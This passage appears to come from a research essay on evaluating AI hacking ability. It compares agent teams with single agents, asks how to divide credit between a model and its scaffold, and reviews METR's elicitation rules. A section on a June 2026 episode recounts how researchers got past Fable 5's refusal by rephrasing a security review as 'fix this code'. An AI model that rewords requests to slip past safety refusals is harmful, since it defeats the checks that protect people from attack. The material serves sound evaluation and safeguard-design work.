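The cost figures are some evidence that extra computing doesn't fully explain the team's better results. A team run cost $4.39 on average, compared with $3.52 for a run of Fang and colleagues' single agent when it was given descriptions of the vulnerabilities. But the team's software removed unnecessary code from web pages before the model read them, so a similar sum could pay for more steps. The two systems were also tested on different sets of vulnerabilities.

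Zhu and colleagues built the same team on two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). Neither team exploited any vulnerabilities. The roles, documents and tools were not enough by themselves, which is evidence that the model matters.

Refusals make the result harder to interpret. Llama refused 31 per cent of the time, and Harding and Sharadin don't count a refusal as an attempt. If that rate applies to whole runs, about 48 of 70 runs failed without a refusal. If it applies to each call to a specialist, nearly every run with nine calls would include a refusal. Llama and Qwen also often repeated the same incorrect approach. Judging by the prices Zhu and colleagues quote, an average Qwen run used about 1.6 million tokens, several times as many as a GPT-4 run, so a shortage of computing doesn't explain Qwen's score of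 zero.

### Conventional programs as helpers

The helpers in a team can also be conventional programs, which follow fixed rules. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model plans an attack on a network and such programs carry out the steps. The model chooses among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or copying data out of it. Other programs suggest routes through the network and record what the attack has found, so the model can look up a fact when it needs it.

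The researchers built 40 practice networks of 22 to 50 computers and gave each system five trials per network. A trial counted as a success if the system reached at least one important computer or set of data. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, Incalmo succeeded at least once in 37 networks. The same model, given a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, succeeded in 3. In a sample of networks, between 47 and 90 per cent of the tasks the command-line version pursued were irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and the network. One run ended with 54,000 tokens in its context, about a fifth of which was a list of file paths from a single command.

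Much of Incalmo's advantage came from the programs around the model. Ten models, including several small ones, each succeeded as planner in 6 to 9 of 10 networks. When Singer and colleagues removed the five broad tasks and left 19 narrower ones, such as reading a file, none of the ten models succeeded in any network. The narrower tasks came from the same library of actions, so the models still had the means to carry out individual steps, but they apparently could not combine many small steps without the structure the broad tasks provided.

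Singer and colleagues also replaced the five conventional programs with agents built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was also the planner in this experiment. The system failed in all three networks they tried when they replaced all five programs at once, but it could still succeed when they replaced one at a time. For example, it reached a target in all three networks when they replaced only the program for moving from one computer to the next.

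Compounding errors could explain much of this. If each of five agents did its job 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed in 17 per cent of runs. Each model-based agent was also limited to ten interactions per task, and the team might have done better with more. An evaluator who tested only the all-model team would have seen no successes and missed that the same model could reach targets when ordinary software did some of the work. Singer and colleagues published that software, so an attacker wouldn't have to write it.

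### What a fair comparison holds equal

To find out whether dividing the work helps, evaluators need to give the single agent the same resources as the team:

- The total token budget should be equal, counting everything that every agent reads and writes.
- The number of attempts should be equal, including attempts inside a team run.
- The single agent should have the same documents and tools, along with any account details or hints in the specialists' prompts.

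Token counts have to cover the whole team because the average per agent can be misleading. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agent teams that build web applications, found that token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, while the total kept rising as the team grew.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) sets out a more detailed method for such comparisons. It tracks thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. A team and a single agent can rarely be matched exactly on all six, so the method uses an asymmetric rule. It credits a team with a gain only if the team beats a single agent that used at least as much of the chosen resources. A single agent that matches the team while using no more of those resources is enough to rule out the gain.

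PACE also gives a formula for how many single-agent attempts use the same number of tokens as one discussion among agents:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of all the tokens in one attempt that the model itself writes. The first term is the number of calls to the model. The second accounts for the extra tokens each agent reads in the others' latest messages. With r at one half, three agents over two rounds use as many tokens as nine single attempts.

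If the team in the practice network used nine times as many tokens per run as the lone model, its pass at 1, which was 10 per cent, is fairly compared with the lone model's pass at 9. A lone model that succeeded on only 1.2 per cent of attempts would reach 10 per cent at pass at 9. It would also fail 20 times in a row about 79 per cent of the time, so the evaluators' results are consistent with the team's only advantage being extra attempts.

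*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a study that repeated one attack scenario 100 times per agent and found success rates from 25 to 85 per cent across models. At rates like these, a single run can succeed or fail by chance, so comparisons based on a few runs are weak evidence of which setup is better.

Some published comparisons of teams and single agents match several resources but leave an important difference. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026) compared a hacking team with a single agent, using the same prompts, tool permissions and elapsed time for both. But a person had to type in the single agent's commands and send back the output, so the single agent may have completed fewer steps in that time.

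### Teams and single agents at matched cost

Much of the apparent advantage of teams disappears when the single model is tested more fairly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one pass by a single model. In 53 of them, the advantage vanished when the single model could answer several times and combine its answers. In one data set covering 14 model-benchmark pairs, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5 per cent of the time. A majority vote over the five agents' answers before the debate scored 74.7 per cent.

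In hacking, getting hold of the file proves which attempt worked, so an attacker doesn't need a vote. The team should therefore be compared with the single model's pass at k. This is even harder to beat than a majority vote, because the single model needs only one correct attempt rather than a majority.

There is also a theoretical argument for the single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write Y for the correct answer, C for everything a single agent can see, and M for the messages that agents in a team pass on. If the agents produce M from C alone, then

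I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much information one thing carries about another. Summarising material for a colleague can lose information about the answer but can't create any. In principle, an agent that sees everything should do at least as well as one that sees only the messages.

Models use long contexts imperfectly, and a good summary may be more useful to them than the full record. The argument also doesn't cover helpers that bring in new information, as Zhu and colleagues' specialists did with their documents. Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require combining several facts, with equal budgets for thinking tokens. The single agent was the best system, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. However, they matched only thinking tokens, and some Gemini models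 appeared to use less of their budget when working alone.

Results vary more on tasks that involve acting and responding to what happens. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, matching the maximum number of steps. Team performance ranged from 80.8 per cent better than a single agent in financial analysis to 70 per cent worse in a planning task set in the game Minecraft. Financial research divides easily into parts that agents can do at the same time, whereas each step of the planning task depended on the one before. On command-line tasks, which include some security work, independent agents did 2 per cent better than a single agent and a team with a central coordinator did 19 per cent worse, but each configuration covered only 20 tasks.

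In an attack on a network, agents can search for weak points in parallel, but they can't use the second computer until they have broken into the first. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested the searching part on 20 deliberately vulnerable programs with three models, using the same prompts, tools and budget limit for each run. A single agent found and confirmed the flaw in 50.8 per cent of runs, three agents working independently in 64.2 per cent, and a team under a central planner in 36.7 per cent.

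The three independent agents had the same prompt and didn't communicate, so their advantage looks like the effect of more attempts. All the systems had the same budget limit, but the reported cost per confirmed flaw implies that a run with three independent agents cost about nine cents and a single-agent run about three. The single agent might have done about as well with three tries. The central planner did badly partly because it was designed to pursue only its first guess, while the single agent could work down a list. The manager in Zhu and colleagues' team could change course, which may be why removing the hierarchy hurt that team so much.

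A team can also improve results without raising the cost. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 30 web-hacking puzzles, with three runs per puzzle. It compared a lone agent, an agent with an evaluator to check its actions, and a full team that also had a planner. Each setup solved 19 puzzles at least once. But the lone agent succeeded in 45 of its 90 runs and the full team in 53, and the average cost per puzzle fell from $0.90 to $0.59. The full team took nearly three times as long as the lone agent.

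In this experiment the team raised pass at 1 from 50 to 59 per cent but left pass at 3 unchanged at 63 per cent. It made GPT-5 more consistent without extending the range of puzzles it could solve. Evaluators who allow many attempts may therefore find little benefit from a team, even if it matters a good deal to an attacker who has only one attempt. The choice of model made a much larger difference than the team did, since the older GPT-4.1, working alone, solved only 9 puzzles.

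### When a model starts its own helpers

In all these teams, programmers chose the roles in advance, but newer systems let the model choose them. Bouchari and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, which can start helpers with their own context windows, prompts and restricted sets of tools. With Claude Opus 4.5, it solved 19 of the 30 puzzles in one run each, matching the best-of-three result of the purpose-built teams, and it rarely started any helpers.

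By mid-2026, subagents were becoming a standard feature. *Behold Mythos!* lists parallel subagents as a feature of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models compares single agents with teams on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. According to jc-aiwiki, a single agent scored 88.0 per cent and a team 93.3. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3 alone and 88.5 as a team, so using a team raised its score about as much as switching to the newer model.

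Natural20's *mythos 5 just got released* adds that teams offered the best trade-offs between score and waiting time. Waiting time matters to customers, but agents working in parallel can use many more tokens than a single agent in the same number of minutes, so the comparison doesn't show how a single agent would do with the team's token budget. Evaluators now also measure how well a model directs other agents. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 lists this ability, called multi-agent orchestration, among the areas tested.

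It is easier to tell whether a team revealed an ability or supplied one when the model itself chose the roles, wrote the helpers' prompts and found the documents. In that case no programmer put an attack method into the planner's instructions, so the knowledge came from the model or from sources it found. Human guidance may still enter through the general scaffold, but much less of it concerns the task. Such a team is close to the model's ordinary way of working, whatever a developer's written rules count as elicitation.

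The threat model also changes, because an amateur who could not have built Zhu and colleagues' team of agents can ask a model for the same result in one sentence and leave it to organise the work. Evaluators can no longer assume that only skilled attackers will have planning and specialist agents.

A test of a "single agent" also becomes ambiguous, because the agent may start helper agents during the run. Evaluators have to check each run's record for helpers and count their tokens along with the agent's own. If a model can start helpers but rarely does, as was the case with Claude Code, its score may understate what it can do. Evaluators could test for this by running the model with helpers disabled, with helpers available, and with instructions to use them, all under the same total token budget.

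## Whether a measured ability belongs to the model or to the whole system

Evaluators always run a model in some scaffold, on some task, and apply a scoring rule to the results, so they never measure the model alone. On one view, the capability they measure is a property of the model, scaffold and test together, and asking how much of it belongs to the model is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. On another view, evaluators can still find out what the model contributed by changing one part at a time. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) defend the first view in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, although in their main experiment they try to isolate the model's contribution, as the second view proposes.

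A measured ability also depends on the test, which is easy to forget. In one experiment, five copies of a small model made 225 attempts to get harmful answers from each of two larger models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. A grading model counted 40 per cent of the attempts on Claude as successes. One of the researchers then read every answer counted as a success and found no usable harmful content in Claude's, whereas 45.8 per cent of the attempts on GPT-4o had produced some. Claude's score therefore fell to zero with no change to the model or the attacks, because the grader had often misclassified its structured refusals as compliance. A single reader is a weak standard, but two automated graders using a published rubric also scored Claude far below GPT-4o.

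### A small model in a hand-built pipeline

Riegler and colleagues' main experiment used LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a 1.2-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. The target was a program of about 550 lines containing nine planted security flaws, each of a different type, and some correct uses of risky functions as decoys.

The full pipeline worked in two phases. In the first, copies of the model with different roles examined the source code and cited suspicious lines. Fixed text patterns also flagged suspicious code, and another hand-written component corrected the category assigned to each flaw. In the second phase, the pipeline ran the program on a hand-made collection of inputs likely to crash it, plus variations that the model generated. AddressSanitizer, a standard tool for detecting memory errors, recorded the crashes.

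With seven agents and three rounds, this pipeline found all nine flaws. The researchers then switched off the hand-made inputs, the text patterns and the category correction. They counted a flaw as found only if the model cited the vulnerable line or wrote an input that crashed the program. The model cited two of the nine lines and never crashed the program. Only one of its citations had the right category, and some of its inputs contained placeholder text instead of a real value.

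They also recorded which component found each of the nine flaws. Hand-made inputs and pattern matching found seven, and a hand-written search for risky arithmetic found an eighth. The model cited the ninth, a password written into the code, but another hand-written search also found it, so the model's one credited contribution was redundant.

Riegler and colleagues say they tuned the pipeline on these same nine flaws, over five versions. To catch the last flaw, an integer overflow, they added a search for the kind of arithmetic that causes it. An earlier version reported a false 100 per cent because it read the answers from comments in the program. They fully accept that the 9 out of 9 is therefore very poor evidence of how the pipeline would do on other software.

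They argue that the gap between nine and zero is still real, which seems only half right. Tuning could not have caused the model's low score, since the tuned parts were off, but it did help produce the high one, so the gap would probably be smaller on an unfamiliar program. The comparison still shows that the model contributed almost nothing to the result on this target, and that reading 9 out of 9 as the model's score would be badly wrong.

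Riegler and colleagues don't claim that scaffolds matter more than models in general, and their results don't show it, because they never varied the size of the model. Their results also come from single runs, and the number of flaws the model finds by citation can vary from zero to four between runs of the same setup.

### Evidence from stronger models

A scaffold can also matter a great deal when the model is capable of doing the work. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentFlow, a system that designs teams of agents automatically. It runs a team, works out which part of the scaffold caused a failure and rewrites that part. With Claude Opus 4.6, AgentFlow scored 84.3 per cent on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. This was the highest score on the public leaderboard at the time. According to Riegler and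 colleagues, scores with the same model ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent across publicly ranked scaffolds.

Outside the benchmark, AgentFlow also used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 to find ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome, two of them critical. This took seven days on a cluster of 192 graphics processors.

The fourfold range comes from a leaderboard rather than a controlled experiment, so entrants can use different amounts of computing. The range also depends only on the highest and lowest scores. A badly broken scaffold at the bottom would widen it without revealing much about how the choice between two good scaffolds affects performance.

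A study with a more careful design reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran three models in each of two scaffolds on simulated laboratory and computing work in eight scientific domains. They made more than 25,000 runs in a set of test environments called Corral. They first estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability from separate questions, then fitted a statistical model to predict success on the tasks. The factors accounted for the following shares of the variation that the statistical model explained:

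| Factor | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning ability | 41.4% |
| The domain and the breadth of the task | 30.1% |
| The scaffold | 1.5% |
| How detailed the text given to the agent was | 0.1% |

However, the share of variation due to the model depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose to compare. Suppose one model scores 20 points above the average and another 20 points below, while one scaffold raises scores by 2 points and another lowers them by 2. The variances are 20² = 400 and 2² = 4, so the model accounts for 99 per cent of the variation. If the scaffolds instead shifted scores by 20 points either way, the model would account for only half, even though the models were the same.

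Both Corral scaffolds were simple: one alternated written reasoning with actions, and the other called tools through a structured format. The models differed much more and included GPT-4o and the considerably newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 1.5 per cent figure is good evidence that the choice between these two scaffolds hardly mattered, but it provides little evidence about specialised agent teams or hand-built attack pipelines.

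In another Corral experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave models part of the record of an earlier successful run before they started. In machine-learning tasks, one or two successful steps were enough to improve results. In chemical analysis, molecule identification and synthesis planning, models improved only when the record was nearly complete. To help with these tasks, a scaffold would have had to supply almost the whole solution.

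*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, examined Terminal-Bench entries whose model and scaffold were both identifiable. Within a fixed scaffold, newer generations of models often raised the success rate by more than 10 per cent, but success rates also differed greatly between scaffolds running the same model.

### Four ways to test who did the work

The most obvious test is to remove the scaffold, but in practice evaluators compare an elaborate scaffold with a plainer one, because it is unclear when a scaffold is fully gone. A model without a command line cannot attack a network, so complete removal would give every model a score of zero. The stripped-down version of Riegler and colleagues' pipeline still had the seven agents, the three rounds and the crash detector. Evaluators therefore need to say what the plainer scaffold contained.

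Evaluators can instead keep the scaffold and swap the model. If a much weaker model does equally well in the same pipeline, the result did not depend on anything particular to the original model. *HarnessSafe* (2026), which tests how well agents resist attacks hidden in their memory, tools and files, makes this kind of comparison by running several models in Claude Code. It also compares complete products. Attacks succeeded 3.96 per cent of the time against Codex CLI running GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.41 per cent against Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.5 Flash. Because both the model and the scaffold differ, evaluators cannot tell from these rates which one made Codex CLI safer.

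Swapping the scaffold shows how much a particular model depends on it, but the result may not carry over to other models. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose scaffolds with several models on six benchmarks and found that the ranking of the scaffolds changed with both the model and the benchmark.

The last test is to run the conventional tools with the model switched off. This takes little effort and would have been especially useful for Riegler and colleagues' pipeline, but they don't report doing it. Their component record suggests that the tools would have found nearly everything on their own. The record isn't conclusive, because the model also generated some of the inputs in the second phase. Evaluators could check whether those inputs mattered by replacing them with random variations.

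### Why the credit has no unique division

Suppose evaluators test each of two models with each of two scaffolds on the practice network and record how often each combination copies the file.

| | Basic loop | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10% | 20% |
| Stronger model | 30% | 80% |

Moving from the weakest combination of model and pipeline to the strongest adds 70 percentage points. Upgrading the model first adds 20 points, and installing the pipeline then adds 50. Installing the pipeline first adds 10 points, and upgrading the model then adds 60. The model's contribution is therefore 20 or 60 points, depending only on which change comes first.

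The difficulty arises because the model and the pipeline interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Without this interaction, the strongest combination would score 30 + 20 − 10 = 40 per cent. The other 40 points appear only when the stronger model is used with the pipeline, and no further testing can show which of the two they belong to.

One possible rule is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It averages each component's contribution over all the orders in which the components could be added, which gives the model 40 points and the pipeline 30. This is a reasonable convention if someone has to publish a single division, but it splits the 40 extra points equally, and nothing in the table requires that.

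It seems better to report the interaction itself. Zhang and colleagues do this with a residual for each combination of model m and scaffold h:

Δ(m, h) = v(m, h) − v(m) − v(h) + v

Here v(m, h) is the combination's score, v(m) is the model's average across scaffolds, v(h) is the scaffold's average across models, and v is the overall average. For the stronger model in the full pipeline, the residual is 80 − 55 − 50 + 35 = 10 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate the residual for the share of runs that finish normally and produce a scorable result, right or wrong, but the same arithmetic works for success rates.

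Whether the model and scaffold interact also depends on whether gains are measured as ratios or in percentage points. If the strongest combination scored 60 per cent instead of 80, the pipeline would double either model's score, and the stronger model would triple the score in either scaffold. Credit could then be divided between model and scaffold using ratios, but still not using percentage points, because the pipeline would add 10 points to the weaker model's score and 30 to the stronger model's.

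In the table, the better scaffold helps the stronger model more. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a search of a real codebase for flaws that were not yet public. The study compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that also included a map of which functions call one another. With the detailed prompt, the severity-weighted yield of security flaws rose by 86 per cent for Gemma-4-31B, a small model, by 36 per cent for GLM-5.1 and by 20 per cent for Composer-2.5. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, it rose by 2 per cent, which is within the variation between runs. No single figure therefore describes this scaffold's effect on all four models. The extra material seems to have partly done for the weaker models what GPT-5.5 could already do for itself.

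### Extending an ability or replacing a missing one

Even if evaluators cannot say exactly how much of an ability comes from the model, they might want to know what kind of help a scaffold gives. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) distinguishes compensation, in which a scaffold extends an ability the system already has, from contortion, in which the scaffold substitutes for an ability the system lacks. A notebook compensates for a person's limited memory, because the person can still remember things without it, only less well. It is contortion when a model "remembers" a fact only because the fact is in its context window, since the model loses the fact entirely when the window is cleared.

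Reynolds proposes testing a system with its full scaffold, with a damaged one and with none. In a made-up example, one system's retrieval score falls from 80 to 70 to 65 per cent, which suggests compensation, while another's falls from 80 to 45 to 20 per cent, which suggests contortion. As a rough guide, drops of less than 20 points at each step point to compensation, while a first drop of more than 30 points, or near-total collapse at the second step, points to contortion. Reynolds also checks whether the system keeps its pattern of strengths and weaknesses and retains what it has learned.

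By this test, Riegler and colleagues' pipeline is clearly a contortion, and their component record independently supports this. But the thresholds work badly when scores are low. Zhu and colleagues' hacking team scored 18 per cent at pass@1, and the single agent scored about 4 per cent. A fall from the team's score to the single agent's would be 14 points, which counts as a moderate drop even though it would remove more than three-quarters of the successes.

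Reynolds would describe a system that scores 90 per cent with contorted scaffolds and 45 per cent without them as having 45 per cent capability plus 45 points of scaffold-dependence. This subtraction credits the scaffold with all of the extra gain that comes from combining it with the model. In the two-by-two table, it would credit the stronger model with 30 per cent and the pipeline with 50 points, although the same pipeline adds only 10 points to the weaker model. Reynolds is trying to measure general intelligence, so it matters whether a system copes when its tools break, but an attacker whose tools are working can use the full 90 per cent.

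### When the division matters

To estimate what a given attacker could achieve, evaluators need to know which combinations of model and scaffold the attacker can obtain, but not how much of the ability comes from each part. Riegler and colleagues' pipeline took months of design work and specialist knowledge that most amateurs lack, but that barrier largely disappears once someone publishes such a pipeline.

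Forecasters, however, have to predict how untested combinations of model and scaffold will perform. Someone who had seen only the first three results in the table might add the pipeline's 10 points to the stronger model's 30 and predict 40 per cent, half the true figure. Someone who expected GPT-5.5 to gain as much as Gemma did from Galea Curmi and Wilde's additions would have predicted too high a figure. It also matters whether the ability will survive a change of scaffold, since an ability that comes mostly from hand-written attack inputs won't carry over when the model is used in a different product.

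The question also arises in deciding who is responsible for testing. Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty should fall on whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do, which in their experiment is the party that builds the scaffold. European law has roles for providers, deployers, distributors and importers, but none clearly fits this party. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Building a scaffold uses no training computation, so it would not make the builder a provider under this guidance.

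Riegler and colleagues intend this duty for people who publish or rely on capability figures, since attackers would ignore it. Credit doesn't have to be divided exactly for the duty to apply. If the developer and the builder of the scaffold could both have foreseen the result, both can have a duty to test. A developer cannot test every scaffold others might build, so Riegler and colleagues ask developers to publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them.

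### The June 2026 export controls

A government that restricts a model needs to know what attackers would lose without it. In the two-by-two table, the result for an attacker who already has the pipeline falls from 80 to 20 per cent if the stronger model becomes unavailable. Restricting the 1.2-billion-parameter model would probably have made almost no difference to Riegler and colleagues' pipeline.

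This became a practical problem in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

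The apparent cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Katie Moussouris, a security expert quoted by Willison (2026), researchers at Amazon used code with known flaws and new code with planted ones. When Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, they asked it to "fix this code" instead. They then manually turned the output into scripts for testing the fixes, which took several steps. Their finding therefore reflected the model together with a prompt, a choice of code and considerable human work.

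Anthropic then swapped in other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. It also discloses that Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw, which the earlier statement omitted. All eight other models it lists, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

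This is good evidence that the suspension did little to keep anyone from getting those particular results. It is weaker evidence that the jailbreak was harmless, because testing on flaws that every model can find doesn't show what only the strongest model can do. The same request might have produced something more dangerous on harder code. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and Fable 5 runs on the same model.

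The government's public statements were brief. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes White House adviser David Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" and that Fable would return to general release. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

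By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government had restricted a model, but Anthropic addressed the problem by changing the system around it. Anthropic's descriptions of its products also fit the view that ability belongs to the whole system. It says that Mythos 5 has unique offensive capabilities and that Fable 5 provides none because of its safeguards.

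In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for judging such findings, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Reviewers score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of target or attack it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn of it.

If the first score is zero, the finding is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, the total sets a level that reviewers can raise but not lower.

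Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with the Log4Shell flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools available at the time. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would presumably score zero as well.

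According to Riegler and colleagues, a finding scores zero when a public tool gives an equivalent result in an equivalent scaffold, within a reasonable time and without extra expert help. This compares two whole systems, so evaluators don't have to divide the credit between the model and the scaffold. But holding the scaffold equal can exaggerate what a jailbreak adds. The smaller models Galea Curmi and Wilde tested gained most from better prompts and context. A public model that fails in the scaffold used for the jailbreak might therefore succeed in a better one that an attacker could also obtain.

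## The rules evaluators use to decide what counts as elicitation

When a test run fails, evaluators have to decide whether to fix the problem and try again or to record a failure. There is no settled theory of which abilities belong to a model, so they use working rules. The most detailed public rules are METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines, written with general autonomous abilities in mind. METR called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed by experiment that its categories of failure behave as it expected.

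### METR's procedure

METR wants to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further elicitation, without making evaluators do all of it. Evaluators do some, then look at the model's remaining failures and ask which ones somebody else could easily fix.

1. Basic elicitation: The evaluators fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue goals, and they give it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, run commands and read their output, and continue with tasks that are too long for its context window. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluators use the one that performs best.
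2. Work on a development set: They run the agent on development tasks, find the most important causes of failure and try to remove them by training the model or improving the scaffold. They stop when they have dealt with every major type of failure, or when they have dealt with the top five and new types keep appearing.
3. Evaluation on a test set: They run the agent on separate tasks and sort the failures that remain. They may still correct some of these, and the rest count against the model.

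The rule about the top five causes of failure limits the work, but it has no other justification. The sixth most important cause on the development tasks could matter most in an attack on a hospital.

### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that works on practically any task and reveals nothing about the model's underlying ability. For example, a bug in the scaffold may cut off the task instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds. A model may also fail because it lacks information, such as today's date or how its own tools work, that the same few sentences in every prompt would supply.

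A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more elicitation would help. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical idea, lose track of something it read earlier, or lack expertise in the subject. A failure caused by the scaffold can also count as real if a better scaffold would take a lot of work to design.

A problem is a tradeoff when evaluators could easily fix it on any one task, but the fix might cause trouble on others. For example, a model that checks every step may use up its token budget before it finishes. Telling it to check less would help on that task but lead to careless mistakes on others.

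| Kind of failure | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix or patch all of them | Fix and rerun, patch the run and continue, or count it as a success |
| Real | Make a good-faith effort to fix them | Leave them as failures |
| Tradeoff | Fix the most important ones, or decide to patch them by hand | Leave them as failures, or patch them if the evaluators chose that option |

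METR's guidance on real failures is slightly inconsistent. Its summary tells evaluators not to fix them on the test set, but its detailed steps let evaluators decide during development to fix a particular real failure in both the development and test sets. Such fixes should only raise the score, so any error they introduce should overstate the model's dangerous capabilities, which is safer than understating them.

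METR suggests identifying a spurious failure by asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction. For example, a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are has a spurious failure, because one reminder could correct it, whereas a model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how much text an approach will use has a real one.

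The lone model in the practice network, which repeated a useless command until it hit its text limit, is hard to classify. METR lists repeatedly selecting the same unhelpful action as spurious, but lists pursuing an unpromising strategy for too long as a tradeoff. The classification depends on the available fix. An instruction not to send an identical command five times in a row would do little harm on most tasks, but an instruction to give up sooner would hurt performance on any task that rewards persistence.

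METR allows evaluators to count a run as a success if its failure is spurious. That would be strange here, since the model had broken into only one of ten computers. Removing the repeated commands and letting the model continue would be more informative.

The choice among METR's three remedies can change a score greatly. If a model has 4 successes, 6 spurious failures and 10 real failures in 20 test runs, its uncorrected score is 20 per cent. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises it to 50 per cent. If the evaluators fix the problem and repeat those six runs, and the model succeeds as often as it did in the other 14, the expected score is about 29 per cent. METR's guidelines permit both corrected figures, so a published score means little unless the evaluators disclose which remedy they used.

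### Outside review and the final declaration

A developer that wants to avoid stronger safeguards has a reason to label a spurious failure as real. METR's answer is that a third party can read the transcripts of the test runs. The reviewer confirms that every failed run comes with an explanation, and that the evaluators had an acceptable reason to leave the failure in place:

- the failure did not appear on the development set;
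- it was real, and the evaluators had tried to fix it without success;
- it was a tradeoff, and their fix for the development tasks did not carry over;
- it remained after they had addressed the five biggest causes.

A reviewer can check most of this against the record. It is much harder to judge whether a failed fix was a serious attempt, because the same failure can remain after an afternoon's work or a month's.

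METR also lists warning signs. Low success on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators overfitted the agent to the development tasks. Scores that vary widely on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean that the task is ambiguous or that the agent sometimes crashes. If excluding or repeating runs significantly lowers the total score, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

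Evaluators need stronger grounds to discard a success than to correct a failure. To exclude a task as memorised, they need specific evidence beyond the model's good performance, such as long verbatim quotations from an existing solution. METR recommends altering and repeating a suspiciously easy task only if it contains a clear bug or if new human trials show that it has become easier. This imbalance makes sense when the developer benefits from a low score, but it is a poor basis for comparing models because a model with more spurious failures would receive more corrections.

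Evaluators can check the whole procedure by applying it to a well-understood model, or to one that its trainers have locked with a password, like the models of Hofstätter and colleagues. If the elicitation is good enough, the lock should not change the final score.

Finally, the evaluators sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. METR asks them to vouch only that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain within a week, since another team that tried 100 strategies might still find one that does. A poorly informed team could honestly sign this, which is a good reason for METR's further suggestion that another team later try to beat the score.

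### What METR has changed since 2024

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, after switching its software to Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from UK AISI. In February, METR published measurements that used Claude Code and Codex as scaffolds. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that even the expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated, so METR needed longer ones to measure stronger models.

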